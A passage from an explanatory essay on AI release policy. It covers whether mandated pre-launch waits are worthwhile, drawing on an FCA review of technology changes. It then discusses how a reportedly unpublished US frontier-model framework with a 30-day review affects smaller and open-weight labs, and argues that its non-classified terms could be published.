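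The log would also let the team check whether its waits help. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that emergency changes in the FCA's review were less likely to fail than ordinary ones. The regulator wasn't sure why, but suggested that people are more alert to risk in an emergency. If a company's rushed changes do no worse than similar changes that waited, the wait may be too long or the objectors may not be reviewing the proposals. A team with three or four exceptions a month would need years to be confident of the difference, so it will learn more by reading what went wrong in each case.

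### Smaller labs and the unpublished framework

Small teams can write their own rule on one page, but they can't plan around the US framework for frontier models because they aren't allowed to read it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework in August. Smaller and open-source labs worried that it would strengthen large companies' position.

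They worry more about being left out than about the 30 days. The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, and companies that work with them didn't know whether they could submit their models anyway. Some argued that customers would prefer models that seemed "government-approved". For example, a school choosing between two tutoring chatbots might well pick the one whose underlying model federal testers had examined, even if the testers had looked only at hacking.

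Excluding small labs from the framework could also help them, as Nolan points out, because they would face fewer obstacles while trying to catch up. A lab with six months of cash and nothing else to sell would spend a sixth of that cash during a 30-day review, whereas OpenAI can earn money from its existing models in the meantime. Nolan quotes no small lab by name, so it's hard to tell how many would prefer to be included.

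Publishing the framework would resolve some of this uncertainty with little harm to security. The government could keep its tests of hacking ability classified and still tell developers which models the framework covers, when the 30 days start and whether their own staff may use the model during that time. A lab of twelve people could then quickly find out whether it needed to allow a month before its next launch.
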